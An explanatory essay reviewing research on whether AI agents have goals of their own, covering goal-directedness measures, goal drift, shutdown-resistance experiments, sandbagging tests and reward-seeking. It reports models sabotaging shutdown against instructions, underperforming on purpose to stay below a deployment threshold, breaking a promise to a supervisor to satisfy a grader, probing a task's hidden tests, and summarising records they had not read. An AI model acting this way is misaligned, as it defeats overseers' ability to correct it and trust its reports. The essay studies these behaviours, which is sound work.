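The triangle's clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than its perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and rules about walls do not easily lead there. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal, but much worse than treating it as an agent that could occasionally change goals. It seems reasonable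 to allow for changes of goal in a model too, when its user changes the request halfway through a session.

Orseau and colleagues also explain why a purely reactive system can count as an agent. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contains a network that can choose a strong move without searching ahead. "It wants to win" describes this network far more briefly than a list of its weights does. A thermostat is a borderline case because a description of its goal is about as simple as a description of its mechanism.

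### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it knew this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider. They object that a method which looks only at what a system actually does might mistake the rock for an agent whose goal is to stop the water. They also point out that if a system makes only one choice between two options, no explanation can be much shorter than the choice itself.

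In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice becomes so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the ice should set off to the left. A mouse with a habit of going right will still go right, rather like Hershberger's chicks.

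The method can also separate ends from means. If someone makes the cheese's arrival independent of where the mouse stands, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. If it keeps adjusting, it wanted to be on the right-hand square for some other reason.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a system trained by reward is generally not an agent after training ends, because it can no longer adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They say a thermostat isn't an agent either, because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had altered the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They also count a trained system together with its training process as an agent.

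A language model can learn from a prompt that its actions now have different effects, as a person can from being told, even though its weights are as fixed as a thermostat's rule. If the model learns that the "up" button on a simulated heater now lowers the temperature, and it presses "down" to warm the room, it has adapted within the session. It is still applying a fixed function to its input, but so is anything that can be described by a policy.

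### How far a goal hypothesis beats chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction into a number. They begin with a possible goal, expressed as a utility function *U*. A system might be good or bad at achieving *U*, so for each level of success they find the most random way of behaving that would reach that level. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. They then see which of these models best predicts the system's real behaviour, and by how much it beats a blind guess:

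MEG(π, *U*) = max E[ Σₜ ( log π′(*d*ₜ | *o*ₜ) − log(1/*n*ₜ) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here π is the system's actual policy, *d*ₜ is its choice at step *t*, *o*ₜ is what it has observed, and *n*ₜ is the number of options. The maximum is over the models π′ built from *U*, and the average E is over what the system really does.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. A model that gives each of the two directions a probability of 0.5 scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

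Multiplying every utility by ten leaves the score unchanged, and a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more evidence. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures only how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Almost any system would score highly under a trivial utility function that rewards whatever the system does, so the investigator has to restrict *U* to outcomes such as getting the cheese.

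### Ten choices and a rival hypothesis

Suppose an office agent orders paper once a week from one of two suppliers, whose prices vary, and it chooses the cheaper one ten weeks in a row. The hypothesis that it aims to keep costs down gives each of these choices a probability of 0.9, allowing for some mistakes. Chance gives each a probability of 0.5. The ten choices together are therefore

(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357

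times as likely on the goal hypothesis as by chance. An observer who began with even odds should now be more than 99 per cent confident of the goal, if these are the only two possibilities. One who began by giving the goal a probability of 1 in 1,000 should now give it about 26 per cent. A single choice of the dearer supplier would have reduced the ratio from 357 to about 40.

But chance is a weak alternative to the goal hypothesis. If the prompt contained the instruction "Each week, order from the supplier with the lower list price," the hypothesis that the agent does what the prompt says would also give each choice a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses would then be exactly 1, and more weeks of the same kind would not change it.

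The observer can separate the two hypotheses only in weeks when they predict different choices. Suppose the supplier with the lower list price adds a delivery charge that makes its total higher. An agent that follows the instruction literally will still order from it, while an agent trying to save money will order from the other supplier, or at least ask. If each prediction has a probability of 0.9 under its own hypothesis, four such weeks in which the agent avoids the delivery charge favour the goal hypothesis by 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

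A sceptic may reply that the agent is still following the prompt, since the person who wrote it obviously wanted to save money. But the sceptic's hypothesis now predicts that the agent will find whatever means bring about the outcome implied by the prompt, just as it would if the prompt had given it a goal. The sceptic and the believer then agree that the behaviour is goal-directed and disagree about whose goal it is, which takes other tests to settle.

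*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a grid-world study that also looks inside a model, warns that success is weaker evidence of the intended goal in a more capable system, because such a system may have a different goal and behave well when that is useful.

### Block towers and unused abilities

A system can also fail at a task for two quite different reasons. It may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. Their measure is

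GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if that was not very well, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities should give it 16.8 cm, and it actually builds towers of 16.2 cm, it scores 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

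The experiments took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four main tasks:

- *Information gathering.* The model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height.
- *Cognitive effort.* The model knew the heights and had to divide all the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
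- *Plan and execute.* It had to build those towers, too. Each action had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and a passage from Wikipedia had a 20 per cent chance of appearing as a distraction.
- *Combined task.* It had to build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate *R*\*, the researchers gave each model the parts of these tasks separately. For example, they asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its error. They then took the real heights from the tower task, added errors like the model's, and calculated which two blocks it would have chosen. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully during the full task as it did when it only had to measure. For the other tasks, they also tested how many arrangements it could think of, how accurately it evaluated them, whether it picked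 the best, and whether it could build a given arrangement.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo), two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and both the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 1.5). Each model attempted every task and part-task 30 times with each number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on information gathering and the combined task were small enough that they might have been due to chance.

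The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so their scores were lower.

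Models may do worse on the undivided task simply because their performance drops as the text grows longer. To test this, the researchers had the Gemini models do the separate parts one after another in a single session. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length was not the whole explanation.

Models that scored high on one task tended to score high on the others. The ranking was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a test where a tower of up to 15 blocks fell down and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This consistency suggests that a model's tendency to use its abilities is fairly general across tasks.

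Encouragement made only a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on information gathering when told in the system prompt to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter and there was no point in trying. The effect was largest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

Training may also have rewarded the models for short answers or for finishing promptly, and a model with those aims would have a reason to stop measuring even if it had the goal of building a tower. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to an animal saving energy. Their method also assumes that a model uses its full ability on the separate parts of the task. If it does not, they will underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score for goal-directedness. The tested models are now old, and the researchers had to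 leave out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

### Goal drift

An agent may drift from the goal it starts with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pressed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly told it to switch. The drift score is how much the share of money invested in stocks that suit the original goal falls under this pressure. An agent that puts 80 per cent of its money into such stocks without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2.

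With a plain statement of the goal, agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and those told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling the agent that this was its only goal significantly reduced drift in every case, whereas a chess program aims at checkmate without such emphasis.

A harder version resembles a devaluation test. The agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means of later reducing emissions, then recognise when to switch. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted from the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

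Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for drift. If agents drifted because they lost track of a goal stated long before, filling the gap with one repeated token should have caused as much drift, but it mostly caused much less. When the researchers instead filled the record with nonsense replies attributed to the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Such an agent is a bit like the overtrained rat, but its habit comes from the session's text rather than its weights, so it disappears when the text is removed.

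Newer models do better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Many carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency department, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first.

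Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. The failures to switch might be habits, but the new instruction came at the top of a long text with nothing to draw attention to it, so the agents may not have noticed the change.

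In other runs, models identified the right goal but only partly carried it out, putting new money into the right stocks while keeping the wrong ones. People can show a similar gap. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* cites a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who knew how their actions affected outcomes, yet kept responding more than healthy people did when an action made less difference. Correctly stating a goal is therefore weak evidence that a model or a person is pursuing it.

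*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that, across three models and three pairs of values, coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but kept following instructions that protected them. If the agents were only continuing a pattern, they should drift about equally easily in every direction, so something other than the prompt and the pattern must be affecting what they do, perhaps preferences from training.

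### The observer's choice of model

All of these measures require someone to decide which goals to consider. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness therefore cannot be measured objectively. On their view, a score measures how well a system fits the investigator's formal model, not a property the system has in itself.

The first example is a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering about both score 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. A score of 0 in this grid is therefore poor evidence that a mouse doesn't want cheese.

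The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or want to secure it for later. Any of these goals would explain the same run, and we can always invent finer distinctions. Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem is very difficult to resolve in general, and that the ambiguities multiply outside toy examples.

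But experiments can settle some of these questions. Balleine and Dickinson's design distinguishes wanting food pellets from wanting food in general, and the delivery charge distinguishes seeking a low list price from seeking a low total. No finite set of experiments will rule out every possible refinement of the goal, but the same is true of a person who orders a coffee. We can usually say she wanted a coffee without knowing whether she would have accepted a slightly smaller cup.

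Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual formal models handle one agent at a time. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Calculating what each mouse should do quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This seriously limits the use of these measures for agents that work with people and other agents, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

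They argue that looking inside a system does not remove the difficulty, because different systems may pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. The experiment shows how hard it can be to identify a purpose from raw weights, but sorting points into two groups is a very minimal goal. Researchers who look for goals in language models also more often study a model's activity while it runs.

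Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability depends on the observer's background knowledge and choice of hypotheses. The answer still isn't arbitrary, because the observer doesn't choose which hypothesis correctly predicts the triangle's next move. Two observers who start with different weights will also usually move closer together as the evidence grows, provided that neither has ruled out the right answer. The choice of hypotheses matters most for something like a thermostat, where the two descriptions are about equally good.

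Rajcic and Søgaard consider a more practical reply, that measures of goals can be useful even if goals may be elusive in theory. They are sympathetic to it, as long as researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for features such as persistence, without first deciding what any of them wants. They admit that a simulation based on today's uses of agents may soon be out of date, because people keep finding new ones.

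## Evidence of goals that the prompt did not supply

An agent can work flexibly towards an outcome that it took from its prompt. Researchers have therefore looked for built-in goals, which a model would pursue without any hint from the prompt. They have studied what models choose, how hard they work, what they do when left alone and how they respond to a shutdown. The results are usually hard to interpret because the prompt may have supplied the goal in a way the experimenters did not intend.

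### Choices between outcomes

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as gaining some money or saving some lives. They put each pair to the model repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for a set of numbers that would account for the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

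P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by one unit of utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones. They were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the preferences were probably unintended. For example, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. No prompt supplied this ranking, so it presumably comes from the model's weights.

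But a ranking is not yet a goal, because the question forces the model to pick an option, and picking it does nothing to bring it about. A model could answer a questionnaire very consistently because its training text contains consistent opinions, and never act on any of them.

Economists prefer to study choices that have consequences, at least within a game. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper on ten open-weight models, used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. A player who cared only about money would keep it all, but most models offered close to half. The paper describes this behaviour with a standard formula for dislike of inequality:

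*U* = *x* − α max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *y*, 0).

Here *x* is what the player keeps, *y* is what the other player gets, α measures how much the player minds having less, and β how much it minds having more. Someone dividing £10 gets a utility of 10 − 10β from keeping everything and 5 from an even split, so they will share equally if β is above 0.5. The models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than experiments usually find in people.

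The models' choices also depended on how the task was presented. They became more self-interested when the researchers presented the decision as a currency exchange. Changing the description from the first person to the third also shifted their choices, though giving them a persona had less effect. In a longer task, in which they accepted or rejected a series of job offers, their apparent patience was even less consistent.

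The currency result is weak evidence against a preference for fairness. Most people who share a windfall with a stranger feel no need to share when they change dollars into euros, because changing currency doesn't seem to involve dividing anything. The effect of changing the grammatical person is harder to explain away, since the money and the players stay the same. Cook and colleagues also saw signs in the models' reasoning that the models recognised the games from the economics literature, so an even split might be an answer remembered from a textbook, or one that makes a good impression on the user.

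### Working harder for a preferred outcome

People show how much they want something partly by how hard they work for it. Researchers have tried this test on seven recent models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, which produced the usual orderly rankings, with more lives saved above fewer, people above animals, and elephants above cockroaches. Then they told each model that it was in a competition and that a winning entry would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its own ranking. The models wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. A panel of three language models judged the entries in pairs, and only unanimous verdicts counted.

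No model produced reliably better work on any task when working toward an outcome it had said it preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives had no more effect than having nothing at stake.

The researchers tested the models on writing because no amount of urging raised their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where they were apparently already doing their best. Their writing had room to improve, since telling a model to take the greatest possible care clearly made its entries better. The researchers also measured 59 features of the texts, such as the number of rare words. After that instruction, 88 per cent of the features moved in the direction the judges liked. With a preferred outcome at stake, 52.5 per cent did, which is about what chance would produce.

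Or the models may not have believed that an essay could save anybody. The researchers doubt this, because the models did write worse entries when the prize was harmful, such as money for developing a biological weapon. This was true even after the researchers excluded outright refusals.

In this last result, the prompt asked for a good essay and the model wrote a poorer one, apparently because of what a good one would lead to. That comes closer to meeting the criterion for a built-in goal than anything in the questionnaires. It could still be a habit, if training has taught models to write thinly about dangerous subjects. Researchers could test this by reversing the consequence, so that a better essay would stop the weapons programme. A model that aimed to prevent harm should then write well, while one with the habit would still write badly.

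### Agents with nothing to do

If an agent has no task, any goals it pursues might seem to be its own. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) put six models in a loop that fed each output back as the next input. The agents could store notes in memory and message a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

None of the 18 agents stayed idle. Seven set themselves projects, including all three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3. One o3 agent chose ant colonies as its subject, invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent scent on bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it reasoned through the code and identified four bugs. Four other agents ran experiments on themselves. One of these, a Gemini agent, predicted that it would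 begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. The remaining seven, including every run of Claude Opus 4.1, explored philosophical questions about their own nature.

The differences between models can't come from the prompt, because all six received the same one. They do reflect something in the weights, and Szeider thinks it is probably the training data and design of each model. (The runs used little or no randomness, so three similar runs of one model are weaker evidence of a stable tendency than they would otherwise be.)

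But the prompt amounted to a request to find something to do. The agent was told "You have no external task and can do what you want," but it was also told that it was autonomous, designed for continuous exploration and obliged to choose for itself what to explore. The operator's replies added to this request. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator explained that the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate.

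A blank message would not be neutral either, since the dialogue format would still give the model the role of an assistant. After the first cycle, the agent's own notes also influence what it does. If those notes mention ants, the next cycle will probably be about ants too, even if the model has no particular interest in ants.

A later experiment with a very different result shows how much the setting matters. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed agents built on ten models among the records of a public service and gave them no task. The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs, but they were idle in 80.3 per cent, and only 18.7 per cent led to a document or a self-chosen task. With an explicit task, 86 per cent of runs produced a document, although the agents opened the records in only half of them, so they often summarised material they had not read.

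Nearly a third of the agents without a task said they needed an instruction, but only 1.2 per cent did in an empty sandbox with no records. Agents seem to take records as a sign of a workplace, where an assistant waits for instructions, and an empty sandbox as a sign that there is nobody to wait for.

The experimenters also tried a prompt that named the files but still set no task. Production stayed about the same, at 19 per cent. In 59 per cent of runs, agents identified something they could do to affect a decision, but they worked on it in only 3.1 per cent. This control makes it unlikely that the agents were idle just because they had missed the relevant files.

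Action without a task isn't necessarily a sign of a goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which the task description was replaced with "xxxx" while agents were partway through household chores, science exercises and online shopping, all simulated in text. The agents often kept acting instead of asking what the task was, and some did so even after remarking that it was missing. They may have been continuing from their earlier steps, which were still in the text. For example, an agent that has just opened a fridge may take something out of it even if no task requires it.

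Runs without a task also can't show that a model will give anything up for its supposed goal. The agent that wrote about ants had nothing else to do. If it had kept returning to ants while a user waited for a tax calculation, that would have been much better evidence.

### Resistance to shutdown

Shutdown tests set an instruction against an outcome the model might want. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model was given a simple task and was notified partway through that its machine was about to shut down. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task. Rates varied greatly between models, and some sabotaged the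 shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly instructed not to interfere.

The wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown both made a large difference. Models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although developers usually train them to give the system prompt more weight.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a similar test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and submit the answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that asking for the next one would shut the machine down. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, so trying to submit its answers early counted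 as non-compliance. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice came | 7% |
| It might receive such a notice and must comply | 84% |
| Complying mattered more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| The shutdown would come only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

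OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, so rare failures remain possible.

The last two rows are the most informative, because a model that aimed to survive should resist more when it faces replacement and should still resist when its work is done. Gemini did neither. It seems to have been protecting the maths task, which came from the prompt. Palisade's researchers have likewise attributed much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks. They found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not end it. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their test, it reduced resistance less than DeepMind's wording did.

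Ambiguity in the prompt may not explain the result in the second row. Someone who sets a task and also says to allow shutdown would normally expect the shutdown to take priority. The prompt supplied both the maths task and the instruction to allow shutdown, but it didn't tell the model to put the maths first. The model did not comply in 16 per cent of runs, and its reasoning in those runs always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. That priority must have come partly from its training. The model could have a built-in goal of finishing whatever it has started, even if it has no built-in goal to do any particular task.

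In the comments, a critic appealed to instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's argument that a system will try to survive because survival helps it achieve its other goals. On this view, a model's obedience to a very clear instruction shows only that it gives instructions more weight than this reasoning. One of the researchers replied that a model may notice that a shutdown would prevent its current task, or training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself. The researcher argued that the first possibility fully explains the experiment, so the experiment is no evidence for the second. The critic answered that the first possibility was what had worried people all along, since a system that reasons this way about one task can do so about any task.

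Both are right about their own question, but the researcher's distinction matters more for attributing goals, because self-protection that lasts only as long as a user's task is a means to a goal the prompt supplied.

Tests of deliberate underperformance need a similar correction. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* describes a test in which a model reads that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50 per cent in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1, which can score nearly 100 per cent, stayed at or below the threshold in 60.5 per cent of runs, as though it wanted to be deployed. But according to the prompt, the testers wanted to see whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often took this to mean that they wanted a low score. In two clearer versions, R1's rate fell to 6.5 and 4.2 per cent, and o3's fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

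However, the clearer versions changed more than clarity. One marked the passage about deployment as something models should ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes at the bottom of the file. Either change could have made the threat seem less relevant without making the testers' wishes plainer. The companion post, *Why did my model do that?*, acknowledges that it can be hard to tell what changing a prompt has altered, and recommends checking the answer by several independent methods. In a discussion of the post, a critic disputed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, and the post's defenders agreed that they were less sure about o3, whose full reasoning they could not read.

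### Boudry and his critic

In an essay at Human Progress, Maarten Boudry claimed that current models are indifferent to shutdown. A reader objected in the comments that Palisade's results contradict this. Boudry replied that the same models resist shutdown in one set-up and comply in another, depending on the wording, which he called "brittle, local policy-following". He thought that a model with the goal of staying alive would defend its existence across contexts, and that these models were playing a role.

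The reader agreed that language models have no stable drive to survive, but pointed out that a system can care about something only in some situations. If a model "cares" about answering a question correctly, in whatever sense a language model can care about anything, then it is natural to say that it also cares about avoiding a shutdown that would stop it from answering. One could deny that it cares about either, but the reader saw no good reason to accept the first and deny the second. Boudry compared this reasoning to finding a few love letters written by ChatGPT and concluding that it is sometimes in love.

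Writing a love letter is a poor comparison for sabotaging a shutdown, because a chatbot that writes one produces the kind of text the user asked for, while a model that sabotages a shutdown disobeys an instruction and changes what happens next. The comparison would be better if the chatbot then acted on the letter, for example by refusing to write to anyone else.

Behaviour that changes with context can be evidence for or against a goal, depending on which changes in context affect it. A woman who carries an umbrella only on wet days has no general attachment to umbrellas, but she wants to stay dry. Similarly, a model that resists shutdown only while it has work to do behaves as if it wants to finish the work. Boudry's objection is stronger when the model's resistance changes because an instruction was moved from the user's message to the system prompt. The move doesn't affect whether shutdown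 would prevent the task, so a model whose resistance depends on where the instruction appears is responding to something other than its goal.

Boudry says he would change his mind and attribute genuine goals to a system that planned over long periods and had stable dispositions across contexts. This standard is demanding but testable, and it doesn't require the system to act without a prompt.

### Pursuing the grader's approval

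The best current candidate for a goal with this kind of stability is approval from whatever grades the model's work. A model trained on rewards from an automatic grader might come to aim at the score itself. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this aim, reward-seeking, from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A program that learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model might also seek reward without hacking it, for example by declining to cheat on a test only because it expects the grader to catch it.

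A model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Their behavior differs only if the model believes that the grader rewards something else. A researcher could state this difference in the prompt. For example, one OpenAI model that was asked for an odd number returned 4 after seeing a stray note that a grader rewarded even numbers. But the note was part of the prompt, so it may have supplied the goal, and a capable model might suspect that it is being tested.

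Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore put the belief into the weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and some other authority wants the opposite. The documents never show a model acting on this.
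2. Train one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Give both copies the same ordinary task, with no mention of either preference, and measure how often each shows the behaviour in question.

The difference between the copies is the grader gap. If *R*(grader wants *f*) is how often *f* appears in the copy that believes the grader wants it, then

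gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, other wants not-*f*) − *R*(grader wants not-*f*, other wants *f*).

The method had to set the grader against another authority because, in early trials with only one, the models reasoned that users would probably share the grader's or the law's preference for a certain style of code. Those trials couldn't show whom the models were trying to please.

The researchers applied it to OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a training run that included no safety training. Most of the behaviours were arbitrary choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. The balance between the other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law) changed comparatively little.

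In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, which it then needed to finish the job. A late version of o3 broke the promise in 87 per cent of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and in 9 per cent when it believed the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by about 2 in the early one.

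This result comes close to meeting the criterion. The prompt didn't tell the model to please a grader, and doing so meant breaking a promise. The same late model also changed its means, keeping its word when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A habit of finishing jobs by any means would not have changed with that belief.

The growth of the gap during training is harder to attribute to the prompt than the gap itself, because the early version received the same coding exercise. A sceptic can plausibly say that the exercise implies a grader, and the models' reasoning in some runs did mention automatic tests. But the exercise doesn't imply that the grader matters more than the people who built the model.

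Højmark and colleagues found that none of the other explanations they considered accounted for the growth, including that later versions had memorised the documents better. They also tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, each to favour a different party: the user, the grader or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests moved in the expected direction. On one style of code, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

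The evidence comes from only one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of them. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. In the promise test, both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because both contained so much about honesty. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports no such effect when the method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

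Even where the effect is real, the goal behind it is uncertain. A model might want approval for its own sake or to avoid changes to some other goal, and the method can't distinguish the two. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first more likely in current models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training would favour equally. For example, a model that aimed to be the version its developers keep would usually have to please the grader too.

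What an agent tries to find out can help narrow down what its goals are. According to Højmark and colleagues, the testing organisation METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used interim submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. That information is useful to someone who wants a high score but of little use to someone who only wants working software.

### Why training might spread such a goal

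Nobody has to reward a trait for training to spread it. Evolutionary biologists describe this with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is success, a bar means an average, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait over one round. Suppose a model considers what the grader will check in half of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the others. The covariance is 0.05 and the average success is 0.7, so the share of attempts in which the model considers the grader rises by about 7 points (0.05 / 0.7), from 50 to 57 per cent. If both success rates stayed the same, the share would reach about 95 per cent after ten rounds.

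*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the equation tracked a simple simulated case very well, though real training is messier. The simulation rewarded only the quality of an action, but actions could also have an irrelevant trait. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. It could not spread if no action had it to begin with.

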